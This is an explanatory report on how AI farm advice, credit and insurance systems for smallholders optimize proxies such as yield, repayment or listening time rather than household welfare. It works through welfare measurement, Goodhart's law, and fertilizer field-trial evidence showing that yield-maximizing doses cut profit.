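# Objective Misspecification in AI Decision Support for Smallholder Farmers

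## How farm advice, credit and insurance systems work and where their goals are set

A smallholder farms a small plot, often under two hectares, mostly with family labor, and eats part of the harvest and sells the rest. According to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), the world has more than 570 million farms, most of them family-run and under two hectares. Software now advises many of these farmers, scores them for loans and determines when their insurance pays out. Its builders tune each system to raise something they can measure, such as yield, repayment or calls answered. Objective misspecification is a gap between that stated objective and the intended goal, so that pursuing the objective can damage the goal. The intended goal here is farmer welfare, meaning how well the household lives over time, given its consumption,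 risk, work and future land quality.

A recommendation that looks profitable on paper can still be bad for a smallholder family that needs the money before the harvest. The household is both a producer and a consumer, and it pays for fertilizer and school fees from the same cash. A rise in the maize price helps it in the month it sells, but hurts it half a year later if its store has run out and it has to buy. If the family could borrow and hire labor freely, and buy food at the price it sells at, these links between farm and household would matter little for farm advice. The family could run the plot for the highest profit and decide afterwards how to use the proceeds. Economists call this case separable, but few smallholders meet its conditions.

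Governments have long offered farmers advice through public field agents, a service known as extension. The main problem is that there are too few agents. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that most countries have one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) puts India's ratio at about 1 to 1,150, which leaves each farmer less than two hours of an agent's working year, including travel. Government agents there reach about 10 percent of farm households, and large farmers are 22 times more likely to get a visit than farmers with less than a hectare. For Kenya, Pethe gives a ratio of about 1 to 5,000, while Collis and colleagues give 1 to 1,000, from a 2012 government document. Either the older figure is out of date or the two sources count different people.

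### The systems in use in 2026

The simplest systems send recorded voice messages or texts to a list of phone numbers. According to the *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) of Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that builds such services with governments, PxD served 46.4 million farmers in 2025, and its costs have averaged $0.58 per user per year since its founding. About 39 million farmers received one product, a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive in their part of India, so the total is a poor guide to how many receive regular advice. PxD (2026) has since announced that the services it supports have reached more than 60 million farmers.

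Fertilizer calculators give site-specific advice, meaning a recommendation computed for one plot rather than a blanket rule for a region. Farmers in the Indian state of Odisha generally follow a blanket rule of 80, 40 and 40 kilograms of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium per hectare, whatever their soil, according to Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo. Rice Crop Manager, a web tool developed for the state in 2015, adjusts these amounts to each field. A similar service in Ethiopia gave tailored recommendations to 49,000 farmers in 2025 and has a goal of 2 million by 2030, according to CGIAR, an international network of farm research centers. Virtual Agronomist, from the nonprofit iSDA, works over WhatsApp and covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries, according to the World Bank. It uses a soil map of Africa with a resolution of 30 meters, so farmers don't need an expensive soil test,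 according to iSDA's *Virtual Agronomist* (2025).

Chatbots built on language models (programs that generate text) let farmers ask their own questions. India's Kisan e-Mitra, which mainly handles questions about government schemes, had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). Farmers and field staff in Maharashtra downloaded another chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, more than 3 million times within a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026).

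A farmer's credit score is a predicted chance of repayment. The lender fits a model to its past loans, using data on the borrowers such as phone use, land records and satellite images of their fields, and then lends to applicants who score above a cutoff. It is harder to establish how many farmers these services reach than it is for advice. CGIAR reports that one Ethiopian platform linked 8,000 farmers to credit and insurance. The data available to lenders is growing quickly, though. India had issued 116.4 million digital farmer IDs by the end of November, and the registry behind them eases access to farm credit and crop insurance, according to IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026).

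Index insurance pays when an index, such as rainfall or average area yield, crosses a threshold, without anyone inspecting the farm. India's national crop insurance scheme, known as PMFBY, relies mainly on area yields, and a companion scheme uses a weather index. The Press Information Bureau reports that the two schemes received over 785 million farmer applications between 2016 and 2025. A farmer who enrolls every season counts many times in that figure.

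Counts of users, plots, queries, downloads and applications cannot be added into a meaningful total, and a service can have a large count of one and a small count of another. Kisan Sarathi, an Indian advisory platform that started in 2021, has 29.5 million registered farmers, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). It has handled 1.92 million queries, or about one for every fifteen registered farmers in five years.

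### One question through a chatbot

Collis and colleagues describe five chatbots that teams in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar built between 2023 and early 2025 with Gates Foundation money. The researchers trace one question through the design that all five share. With the rain late, a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones the service and asks in Swahili when she should plant. A speech-recognition model transcribes her question, and a translation model puts it into English. A classifier tags it as a question about beans that needs weather data, and the software fetches a forecast from an outside provider.

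The language model then receives the question and the forecast, along with planting advice and calendars retrieved from a library of farm documents. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives engineers more control over what the model draws on because they can vet the library. Most of the teams loaded dozens of sources, and some loaded more than a hundred. The model composes an answer, the translation model puts it into Swahili, and a speech synthesizer reads it out. She hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

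She asked for the best time to plant, but no step in that chain defines "best". The planting calendar comes closest, since whoever wrote it must have had some outcome in mind, most likely yield. But a family whose food store is nearly empty might prefer an earlier, smaller harvest, and one with paid work on offer in planting week might prefer to wait. An objective is the quantity that a system, or the team that tunes it, tries to raise or lower. The answer the Embu farmer received has an objective even if nobody wrote it down.

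### Five places where a goal enters

Goals get into these systems through training labels or rewards, the recommendation formula, the metric used to compare versions, the contract or loan rule, and the funder's performance target. Different people usually control these, and their goals may differ.

A model learns to reproduce whatever its training data marks as correct. For a credit score, the label is usually whether a past borrower repaid, so the model learns to predict repayment but learns nothing about whether the loan left the family better off. For a language model, the label may be a reference answer, or a reward that rises when a human rater likes the reply. Collis and colleagues asked agronomists to rate chatbot answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility, none of which measures farmers' income. They used the ratings to evaluate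 models, but a team that trained a chatbot on such ratings would be teaching it to give answers that agronomists consider good.

In a fertilizer calculator the goal sits in the formula. A common rule for nitrogen is:

nitrogen dose = (target yield − yield without nitrogen) ÷ extra grain per kilogram of nitrogen

A rice plot might yield 3,500 kilograms per hectare without nitrogen and gain 20 kilograms of grain for each kilogram applied. A target of 5,000 kilograms then gives a dose of 75 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and a target of 6,000 gives 125. The soil data may be perfect in both cases, but the dose still depends on a target yield that somebody chose, and the rule doesn't include prices. The results that developers publish often indicate what goal they chose. Gakhar and colleagues report a yield gain of 17 to 19 percent for Rice Crop Manager, whereas CGIAR reports for Ethiopian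 wheat both a yield gain of 16 to 25 percent and an extra $412 to $580 of profit per hectare.

Once a service is running, its team compares versions of it, typically with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to version A or B. The team keeps whichever version scores higher. PxD has run almost a hundred of these tests. In its Nigerian pilot, which calls about 10,000 farmers once or twice a week, the team records identical messages with male and female narrators and compares engagement, meaning use of the service. PxD's *Experiment Registry* has a category for trials with "service engagement" as the outcome, including tests of call length and the number of messages. The Innovation Commission's *Digital Agriculture* (2023) reports that farmers listened for 18 percent longer after Ethiopia's phone service simplified its registration. PxD says that comprehension, trust and engagement come first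 and make later impact possible. This approach is sensible, and PxD also runs slower trials that measure yields and production costs. But listening results can arrive within days, while a harvest takes months, so teams are likely to base many more design decisions on listening.

Some goals are set in insurance contracts and loan rules. An area-yield policy typically pays the insured sum times the proportional shortfall, (threshold yield − area yield) ÷ threshold yield. With a threshold of 2,000 kilograms and an area average of 1,500, every insured farmer in the area gets a quarter of the insured sum, whether they lost everything or nothing. This mismatch between payouts and losses is called basis risk. In Indian states that have adopted the government's technology-based yield estimates, the national crop insurance scheme, PMFBY, gives those estimates at least 30 percent of the weight, the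 Press Information Bureau reports. The model's training goal then affects the payout, and a model can do well on average across years but badly in the droughts when families most need the money. In lending, someone still has to choose the cutoff score and the repayment date, however accurate the credit score is.

Funders mostly set targets for reach. PxD aims to serve over 100 million farmers by 2030, and the World Bank says its AgriConnect program will transform farming for 300 million smallholders. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the Indian government's policy institute, describes a national chatbot launched in February 2026. Four months after the launch, the article lists the 140 million farmers in its title as an impact metric, and it puts the number of land-owning farmers in the country at 110 million. Water researchers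 whose views appear in the article would rather judge the platform by better decisions, smaller losses and protected livelihoods. Collis and colleagues suggest that funders of shared software for these services tie grants or bonuses to measurable adoption by states and other organizations, because paying for publication alone produces tools that nobody uses. This fixes that problem and sets a target more closely tied to farmers' use of the tools, but it still doesn't measure their income.

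### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Most of these quantities are proxies, measured in place of the outcomes that matter. Minutes of listening, for example, stand in for whether the farmer learned something useful. Using a proxy is reasonable in itself, because measuring welfare takes years and expensive surveys, and a team needs something to guide its decisions in the meantime. The objective is misspecified when pursuing the proxy can do harm. If a nitrogen rule sets the target yield so high that the last bag of fertilizer costs more than the extra grain is worth, a farmer who follows the advice gets the promised harvest but earns less than they would have with less fertilizer.

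Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Suppose the farmers who listen longest to a voice service are at first the ones who find it most useful, and the team begins to choose versions by minutes heard. It picks slower narrators, then longer introductions, then messages that give the planting date last. Listening time rises but no longer reveals much about usefulness, because the team has found ways to increase it that don't make the service more useful. Unlike the nitrogen rule, which was bad from the start, listening time may have been a decent proxy until the team began selecting on it.

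### Wrong goals, wrong facts and conflicted advisers

Bad advice can also have causes other than a misspecified objective, and these need different remedies. Some of it is false, and some results from errors in transcribing or translating the farmer's question. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi-speaking farmer who said "mushroom", pronounced "mushraum". The speech software transcribed it as "machchharon", the translation model rendered that as "mosquitoes", and the farmer got an irrelevant answer. In other cases, translation software turned "paddy" into "money". The system's objective may have been good in these cases.

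Advisers who earn money from what they recommend pose a different problem. In India, commercial input dealers partly make up for gaps in public extension, and Pethe points out that their sales depend on their advice. A dealer who oversells pesticide may know the crop very well and understands his own objective, but that objective differs from the farmer's. The remedy is to change who pays him, or at least to make sure the farmer knows that he profits from the sale. The distinction between dealers and other advisers is not sharp, since a nonprofit whose next grant depends on its user count has a milder version of the same problem.

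One way to tell a wrong goal from a wrong fact is to ask whether the advice would change if only the facts were corrected. In Pethe's example, a Kenyan farmer photographs her maize, and an app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys crops, but recommends a chemical spray she cannot afford. If the app would have suggested something cheaper had it known her budget, it lacked a fact. If it would still have recommended the spray, because its builders aimed for the most effective treatment, the goal was wrong. Cases like hers are common. Collis and colleagues report that in a survey of over 800 users of the five chatbots, half of those who had not applied the advice blamed unavailable inputs or lack of money.

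Better models should greatly reduce the factual errors. The agronomists in that project already rated several language models very highly, with no statistically significant difference between them. Much of the remaining trouble is in speech recognition for smaller languages, which improves when teams collect recordings for it. A better model can also prompt the farmer for her budget before recommending a spray.

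None of this corrects a wrong objective, and greater accuracy can even make the harm worse. When nitrogen costs money, the dose that maximizes yield is normally higher than the dose that maximizes profit. A more accurate crop model with a yield objective will therefore recommend too much nitrogen more consistently, whereas a crude model would sometimes have recommended too much and sometimes too little.

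A better language model does not change how the team, the lender and the funder make their choices. The team still picks the version that farmers listen to longest, the lender still sets the cutoff, and the funder still counts users. This holds even though a modern model has probably learned enough about farming, including that farmers care about money, to often suggest the cheaper remedy unprompted.

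## Defining and measuring farmer welfare

Before anyone can say that a target such as yield or listening time is a bad one, they need to know what it stands in for. Economists often write the welfare of a farm household as a sum over seasons:

W = E[ Σ βᵗ (u(cₜ) − v(Lₜ)) + βᵀ V(S) ], summed over seasons t = 0 to T − 1

Here c is what the household consumes in a season, including the food it grows and eats, and L is the number of days its members work. The function u converts consumption into utility, meaning how much good it does them, and v converts days of work into utility lost. S is the soil stock at the end (the nutrients, organic matter and acidity a plot carries from one season to the next), and V is what that soil is worth to the family. E is the probability-weighted average over possible weather and prices. The discount factor β, a number slightly below 1, gives later seasons less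 weight. At 0.9 per season, utility ten seasons from now counts about 35 percent as much as utility today.

This formula reduces roughly to net revenue, the value of the harvest minus the cost of inputs, if the evaluator looks at only one season and one plot, treats every dollar as equally valuable, and leaves out family labor and soil. Each of these simplifications is harmless for some farmers but badly misstates the welfare of others.

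The assumption that every dollar is equally valuable fails most clearly for the poor. Each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the last, because a family buys food first and less necessary things later. A common choice for the utility function u is the logarithm of consumption, c. For a household that lives on $600 a season, gaining $200 then raises utility by ln(800/600), or 0.29, while losing $200 lowers it by 0.41, about 1.4 times as much. For a household living on $3,000, the same gain and loss change utility by nearly equal amounts, 0.065 and 0.069. A more sharply curved function, u = −1/c, makes the utility loss exactly twice the utility gain for the poorer household. The loss outweighs the gain because losing $200 means skipping meals, while an extra $200 buys something less urgent. The calculation doesn't assume that people have a special dislike of losing.

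Advice can therefore raise average income and still make a poor family worse off. Suppose a new seed gives the $600 household an even chance of gaining $220 or losing $200. Its average income rises by $10, but its expected utility falls.

### Measurement choices that can reverse a verdict

An evaluator who accepts the formula still has to put numbers into it, and several choices that seem like routine accounting can change the result from success to failure.

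A measure of farmer welfare depends partly on the price it assigns to grain that the family eats. Suppose fertilizer advice costs a household $50 to follow and produces 200 extra kilograms of maize, all of which it eats. At the farm-gate price of $0.20 per kilogram that a trader pays at harvest, the maize is worth $40 and the household loses $10. At the $0.35 that the family would pay in a shop six months later, the maize is worth $70 and the household gains $20. The right price depends on what the family would have done without the extra grain. If it would have run out and bought maize, the shop price is more accurate, although the gain shrinks to $6 if a fifth of the grain spoils in storage. If the family already had enough and would sell the surplus at harvest, the farm-gate price is correct.

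Family labor raises a similar problem, since nobody pays a wage for it. A weeding schedule that adds $40 of net revenue but takes 20 more days of family work is a gain of $40 if the evaluator treats those days as free, and a loss of $20 if the evaluator values them at a casual wage of $3 a day. The break-even wage is $2 a day. In planting week, when neighbors are hiring, the family's time may well be worth $3 a day. In a slack month it may be worth much less, though hardly zero, because people also value rest.

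Labor is often too large a cost to leave out of a profit calculation. Ambler, Balana and colleagues (2024), in *Take-up of Cash Loans vs. Agricultural Input Loans*, surveyed clients of Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company that arranges farm loans and runs a phone advice service. These farmers spent two to three times as much on labor as on fertilizer, so a calculator that subtracts only the cost of fertilizer would leave out a larger expense. Depending on the group, 30 to 46 percent also said they had too little labor to use their inputs effectively.

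The number of seasons measured matters whenever costs and benefits arrive at different times. Lime, which reduces soil acidity, might cost $40 and add $25 to the harvest in each of three seasons. After one season the farmer is $15 behind. After three, with gains discounted by a factor of 0.9 per season after the first, she is about $28 ahead. Conversely, a practice that depletes the soil looks best in its first year, so measuring only that year can overstate its benefit. A single season may also have had unusual rain or prices. The agricultural economist Oyakhilomen Oyinbo and his co-authors surveyed Nigerian maize farmers in three successive years for their trial of fertilizer advice. Repeated surveys cost more but are much safer than relying on one harvest.

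Evaluators also have to decide whether to count one crop or the household's whole income. Nearly all the Crop2Cash clients grew maize, and between 30 and 45 percent also grew beans. If maize advice helps a family earn $50 more from maize but takes land and weeding away from beans that would have brought in $70, the family loses $20 overall, but a survey that covers only maize would show a gain.

Percentage gains in profit can also mislead, because they depend on how large the profit was to begin with and which costs were counted. *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* (Vota, 2026) describes research by Retsef Levi and colleagues on an online market platform in the Indian state of Karnataka. The platform raised paddy prices by 5 percent, which the researchers converted into profit gains of 36 to 159 percent. Both figures can be right because profit margins are thin. A farmer who sells $500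 of rice, with $250 of cash costs and $200 of family labor, makes a profit of $50. A 5 percent higher price brings in another $25, so profit rises by 50 percent. If the evaluator doesn't count family labor as a cost, profit starts at $250 and the same $25 is a gain of only 10 percent. The family can buy the same amount in either case, so the dollar gain is the more useful figure.

### Whose welfare within the household

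The calculations so far treat the household as one person. Suppose instead that a husband controls $360 of a couple's spending and his wife controls the $240 she earns selling vegetables. On an app's advice, he plants a cash crop on her vegetable plot. He gains $100 and she loses $60, so household income rises by $40. If they don't share the money, his utility rises by 0.25 and hers falls by 0.29, so their total utility falls slightly. She might also do all 20 days of extra weeding from the earlier example, while he sells the crop.

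An evaluator can deal with this by calculating welfare for each adult, but must then interview each adult separately about work, spending and control of income. Many surveys cover only the registered farmer, who is usually a man. Ambler and colleagues interviewed 276 farmers, of whom 35 were women. The choice of device also affects who receives advice. At the start of a trial in Kenya, researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) found that women were more likely than men to be the sole owner of a basic phone.

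Some researchers try to change the balance within the household directly. In *Uptake of Best Management Practices by Rice Farmers in Nigeria*, Arouna, Dillon and colleagues plan to test whether combining women's empowerment training with digital and in-person advice increases the use of better practices and machinery. Higher adoption alone would not show whether the women are better off, because a machine might relieve them of heavy work or take away their paid work.

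### What each measure misses

Nobody observes W directly, so evaluators use one or more of the following measures.

| Measure | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | Family labor unless charged, risk, other income, future soil | A detailed interview after harvest about quantities, prices and inputs |
| Consumption | Work, soil, and who in the family gets what | A long interview about food and purchases, ideally repeated during the year |
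| Food security | Everything except food, and changes among families who already eat enough | A short set of questions about skipped meals and worry, best asked in the lean months |
| Assets | Brief hardship, and debts unless the survey asks | A quick list of animals, tools and housing, but years of waiting for it to change |
| Reported well-being | Harms that people haven't noticed, and gains they have become used to | A few minutes by phone |

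Consumption comes closest to the main term of the formula, and it already reflects whatever the household did to cope with a bad harvest. Over short periods, though, it can hide a loss. A household can keep eating normally for a season by selling a goat, and only a list of assets would reveal the sale. Net revenue shows the effect of farm advice more directly, but it varies so much between farms and years that a modest gain is hard to detect without a large sample.

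These difficulties influence what researchers commit to measuring. The registry entry for *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a randomized trial of the chatbot Farmer.Chat in Kenya. Its primary outcomes are use of advice, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' agency, meaning their ability to make their own decisions. Income, consumption and food security are secondary. In *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, a trial with 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria, the outcomes include yield, gross margin, trust and agency. The welfare formula has no separate term for agency, so it counts an extra $50 earned by obeying an app the same as an extra $50 earned by a farmer's own judgment, and some people would reasonably object to that.

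Companies and funders routinely use reported measures because they are cheap to collect. 60 Decibels (2025), a firm that surveys the customers of social programs, gave Farmer.Chat a net promoter score of 63, which is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend the service minus the percentage who would not recommend it. That score was in the top fifth of the firm's benchmarks. But 87 percent of users also said they had no good alternative, and people in that position may recommend a service that helps only a little.

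Reported income can also mislead as a measure of welfare. *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, cites a 70 percent rise in income that Crop2Cash farmers reported. The project ran from November 2022 to July 2024. Nigerian inflation peaked at 43 percent during the 2023–24 dry season, according to Ambler and colleagues. If farmers were comparing amounts in naira, one year of inflation at that rate would reduce a 70 percent gain to 19 percent in real terms. The figure also lacks a comparison group of neighbors without the service.

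### What farmers want from digital advice

Nigerian farmers value digital advice for helping them sell more rather than grow more, according to IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (November 2026), an account of the Crop2Cash service. This is a problem for a team whose objective is yield. A farmer with only one trader to sell to may gain little from a larger harvest, but she can earn more from the harvest she already has if she finds a better buyer.

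In a survey of 1,374 Nigerian farmers that 60 Decibels summarizes, 65 percent sold produce but only 4 percent had used digital tools to do so. This probably reflects what was available rather than a lack of interest, since few of the services offered price information. One Kenyan farmer in a parallel survey by 60 Decibels valued the time saved: "I did not waste time going around to look for buyers." Her saving would count in the work term of the welfare formula but would not affect a yield figure.

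Vota argues that market services raise incomes only where they give the farmer a second buyer. When researchers told potato farmers in West Bengal the wholesale price, the farmers' average selling price did not change, because they still had to sell to the same village middlemen. Karnataka's platform raised prices for paddy but not for cotton, where a few traders dominated. Growing advice has a modest average effect. Vota cites a review by Robert Beach and colleagues that put the income gain from digital information at 6 percent, with a confidence interval of 2 to 9 percent, although five of its ten income studies found no significant change. A gain of that size can easily justify growing advice if the service is cheap.

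Not all farmers put selling first, either. Among the Farmer.Chat users who recommended it most warmly, 76 percent praised its detailed farm advice, though they could only praise what the chatbot offered. A better test is to ask what farmers would pay for different kinds of advice. *Try Before You Buy* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens, 2026) reports that farmers in Nigeria without previous access would pay about $1 to $2 a year. Those who had received two years of free tailored advice would pay 19 to 85 percent more, and the increase was clearest for soil fertility and market information. Even these higher amounts did not cover the cost of delivery. Willingness to pay is also a biased measure, because a family short of cash will offer little for something it values highly.

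An experiment by Ambler and colleagues shows how much farmers' measured preferences depend on the way they are asked. In focus groups in May 2023, Crop2Cash clients had said that a small cash loan would help them pay for labor and equipment. The researchers then studied 286 farmers whom the company had approved for a loan of 200,000 naira for fertilizer, seed and chemicals. They randomly offered some farmers an extra 10 percent in cash, others an extra 10 percent in inputs, and the rest nothing more. About 60 percent of those offered extra inputs accepted, compared with only 40 percent of those offered cash. Yet when asked whether they would accept a cash loan, 92 percent of farmers in the input group said yes.

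Another question in the same survey matched farmers' decisions much better. When asked to choose between the two loans for the next season, between 77 and 93 percent of farmers in each group chose inputs, which fits what they had accepted. This question made farmers weigh one loan against the other, whereas asking whether they would like a loan encourages them to say yes. The refusals also do not clearly show a lack of need, because the cash on offer was worth about $18, perhaps too little to solve a labor shortage, and some farmers may have feared the debt. Only one of the 286 had repaid in full by the end of the loan period. Farmers with more than a hectare accepted cash and inputs equally often, so Crop2Cash's clients may not all want the same thing.

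### Who should define welfare

Outside researchers have good reasons to insist on a common measure. A funder deciding between a chatbot in Bihar and a loan program in Nigeria cannot compare "farmers liked it" with "farmers felt more secure". People who have been poor for a long time may expect little and report being satisfied with it. Farmers may not notice a slow loss of soil fertility until it has become expensive to reverse. And the farmer who states a household's priorities may be a husband whose wife has different ones.

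The opposing argument is that outsiders have often chosen badly. Vota cites a count of digital farm services in Africa in which advice accounted for 68 percent of registrations and links to markets for 8 percent, which is odd if farmers most need help with selling. In an article on allAfrica, a Kenyan avocado farmer tells a researcher, "We don't need another app." He needed crates to stop his fruit getting smashed on the way to the buyer. Nigerian agricultural experts interviewed by Alo (2026) for *Research-policy disconnect undermines agric interventions* complain that researchers often set priorities without properly considering farmers, and want farmers to help design the research. IFPRI's *Rethinking digital inclusion* makes a similar case for giving users a say in how advisory services work. Farmers also know things that surveys rarely capture, such as which month the food runs out and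 when the school fees are due.

The two sides disagree less about the formula than about who should set the values in it. Almost everyone agrees that food, work and future harvests matter. But the family is the best authority on how many days of work $20 is worth to them, and on how much income they would give up to avoid a bad year. Suppose one recommendation adds $60 of income and 30 days of work, and another adds $40 and no work. An evaluator who values the work at a market wage of $2 a day will prefer the second. A household with grown sons and no jobs nearby may sensibly prefer the first, and a team can find this out by offering them the choice.

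This favors having researchers fix the list of things to measure and letting farmers decide how much each item counts, through choices with real consequences. A fixed list prevents evaluators from leaving out soil or women's work because it is inconvenient. A funder that has to compare programs across countries still needs a common unit. Consumption per person is probably the best, as long as the evaluator also records days of work and the state of the soil, and interviews women separately.

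## Checking a yield target against profit

Many fertilizer recommendations aim for the highest yield a field can produce, or close to it. A farmer who has to buy the fertilizer usually earns more with a smaller dose. Comparing net revenue is enough to show this, although risk, family labor and soil also affect which dose is best for the household.

### The two best doses

Let f(x) be the yield from x kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, p the price of a kilogram of maize, and w the price of a kilogram of nitrogen. Ignoring costs that don't change with the dose:

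net revenue = p · f(x) − w · x

The marginal product, f′(x), is the extra grain from one more kilogram of nitrogen. It normally shrinks as the dose rises, because the crop runs short of something else, such as water or phosphorus. Yield peaks where f′(x) = 0 and another kilogram adds nothing. Net revenue peaks where the extra grain is worth what the nitrogen costs, so p · f′(x) = w, or f′(x) = w/p. Since nitrogen has a price, net revenue peaks at a lower dose than yield does.

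Suppose a field given x kilograms of nitrogen per hectare yields 1000 + 20x − 0.1x² kilograms of maize per hectare, maize sells for $0.25 a kilogram, and nitrogen costs $2.50 a kilogram. The marginal product is 20 − 0.2x, which reaches zero at 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, so that dose maximizes yield. Profit is highest where the marginal product equals the price ratio w/p, which is 10. Solving 20 − 0.2x = 10 gives a dose of 50 kilograms per hectare.

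| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Yield (kg per hectare) | Cost of nitrogen | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $0 | $250.00 |
| 25 | 1,437.5 | $62.50 | $296.88 |
| 50 | 1,750 | $125.00 | $312.50 |
| 75 | 1,937.5 | $187.50 | $296.88 |
| 100 | 2,000 | $250.00 | $250.00 |

A farmer who follows the yield target harvests twice as much maize as she would without fertilizer but makes no extra profit. The first 50 kilograms of nitrogen add $62.50 to her profit. The next 50 cost $125 and add 250 kilograms of maize worth $62.50, a loss that cancels that profit.

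Net revenue changes very little near its peak, so a dose 10 kilograms too high or too low costs this farmer only $2.50. A calculator that maximizes profit using rough soil data would therefore serve her much better than one that maximizes yield using perfect soil data.

The harm a yield target does also depends on how much fertilizer farmers already use. Yield and profit both rise up to 50 kilograms, so for a farmer who uses none, the advice to use more is at least correct. If she distrusts the advice and applies half the recommended amount, that happens to be the most profitable dose.

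The gap between the two doses also depends on the shape of the curve. Some crop models assume that yield rises in a straight line until another nutrient runs out, then stays flat. If each kilogram of nitrogen adds 15 kilograms of maize up to a dose of 60 kilograms and nothing beyond, both targets give 60 as long as a kilogram of nitrogen costs less than 15 kilograms of maize, so a yield target would do no harm on that field. But fields in a region level off at different doses, which makes the average response smoother, so a blanket dose chosen for the highest average yield is still likely to be higher than the most profitable one.

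### Field trials in western Kenya

In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) measured both yield and profit on ordinary farms in Busia, a fairly poor district of western Kenya. They ran six trials over three years, starting in July 2000. They picked farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools and measured out three adjacent 30-square-meter plots on each farm.

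In the early trials, one plot received calcium ammonium nitrate, a nitrogen fertilizer, when the maize was knee-high. A second received the full package that Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding Technology Adoption* describes this package as hybrid seed and a teaspoon of diammonium phosphate at planting, then a teaspoon of calcium ammonium nitrate two months later. On the third plot, the farmer grew maize as usual, with traditional seed and no fertilizer. Several trials also compared the official dose of the nitrogen fertilizer, one teaspoon per planting hole, with half a teaspoon and a quarter teaspoon. A Dutch charity paid for the inputs, and its staff helped apply them and weighed the harvests.

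The rate of return in the table below is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, divided by that cost. Standard errors, in percentage points, are in brackets.

| Treatment | Mean yield gain | Median yield gain | Mean return over the season | Median return | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter teaspoon | 28.1% (6.8) | 8.9% | 4.8% (38.8) | −27.7% | 112 |
| Half teaspoon | 47.6% (6.1) | 24.3% | 36.0% (16.9) | 23.9% | 202 |
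| One teaspoon | 63.1% (8.2) | 30.6% | −10.8% (8.4) | −16.9% | 274 |
| Official package | 90.6% (15.4) | 48.7% | −38.9% (10.4) | −49.4% | 85 |

The official package produced the highest yield and lost the most money. The ministry had based its advice on results from experimental farms, where fertilizer and hybrid seed raised yields by 40 to 100 percent, and the average gain in Busia fell within that range. The ministry's yield estimate was therefore about right, and correcting it would not have changed the recommendation. Duflo and colleagues point out that the package could still be profitable on farms with better complementary inputs. The trials also can't separate the effects of the package's hybrid seed and its extra fertilizer.

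If using half a teaspoon across a plot cost $1, the return figures imply that it brought back $1.36 of maize. A full teaspoon would have cost $2 and brought back about $1.78. As a rough estimate, the second half-teaspoon therefore returned only about 42 cents for an extra $1, assuming that the farms and seasons behind the two averages were similar.

Some of these results are much firmer than others. The loss on the official package is nearly four standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. The gain from half a teaspoon is about two standard errors from zero, which leaves its true size very uncertain, and the loss on a full teaspoon could be chance. The quarter-teaspoon result is almost no evidence about profit. At the maize price and base yield of the half-teaspoon plots, its yield gain should have produced a return of about 60 percent, rather than 4.8 percent. The trial therefore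 doesn't show that a very small dose is unprofitable.

Every median is lower than its mean, so a minority of very good results pulled the averages up, but the typical farmer still gained from half a teaspoon.

The profit estimates depend heavily on the maize price. Most of the farmers bought maize late in the season, after their own had run out, so the researchers valued each harvest at the price just before the next harvest. That was 40 Kenyan shillings for a tin of about two kilograms after the short-rains harvest, and 25 shillings after the long-rains harvest. Farmers who sold straight after the harvest would have earned less, and if their price was more than about 26 percent lower, even half a teaspoon would have lost money on average. The full teaspoon and the official package lost money even at the higher price.

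Duflo and colleagues also compared the whole range of outcomes. Before they subtracted the cost of fertilizer, harvest values were higher on the fertilized plots at every percentile. After they subtracted it, the two distributions crossed at about the 13.5th percentile, so the worst fertilized plots left less money than the worst unfertilized ones. That difference matters to a family that can't afford a bad season. The comparison is between distributions, not between plots on the same farm, so it doesn't mean that 13.5 percent of farmers lost money.

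Tailoring the recommendation to each farmer might not have helped much. Education, land, income, past fertilizer use and location together explained only 8 percent of the variation in returns, though the plots were tiny and the measurements noisy, so real differences between farms may have gone undetected. Halving the blanket dose would have fixed most of the problem without any software. On the average maize area of 0.93 acres, half a teaspoon of fertilizer per hole added about 1,100 shillings of net income, more than a month's farm wages.

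### When yield is a fair proxy

If two recommendations cost the same to follow and the crop sells at the same price, the one with the higher yield also has the higher net revenue, so yield is a good way to choose between them. This applies to a lot of useful advice, such as when to apply a given bag of fertilizer, how deep to place it, or which of two equally priced seeds to plant. The reasoning no longer holds if the higher-yielding method takes many more days of work.

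Results from Nigeria fit this pattern. *One Size Fits All?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of RiceAdvice, an app that recommends the type, amount and timing of fertilizer for rice. The comparison farmers received the usual blanket advice. Households that received the app's advice raised their yields by 7 percent and their profits by 10 percent, without using more fertilizer overall. These figures are consistent, since a 7 percent rise in revenue would raise profit by 10 percent if costs were 30 percent of the original revenue and stayed fixed.

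Profit can also rise while yield stays the same. Suppose better timing lets the maize crop in the worked example use 25 percent more of the nitrogen the farmer applies. She can cut her dose from 50 kilograms to 40 and still harvest 1,750 kilograms, which saves her $25. A team that tracked only yield would see no improvement and might drop the timing advice.

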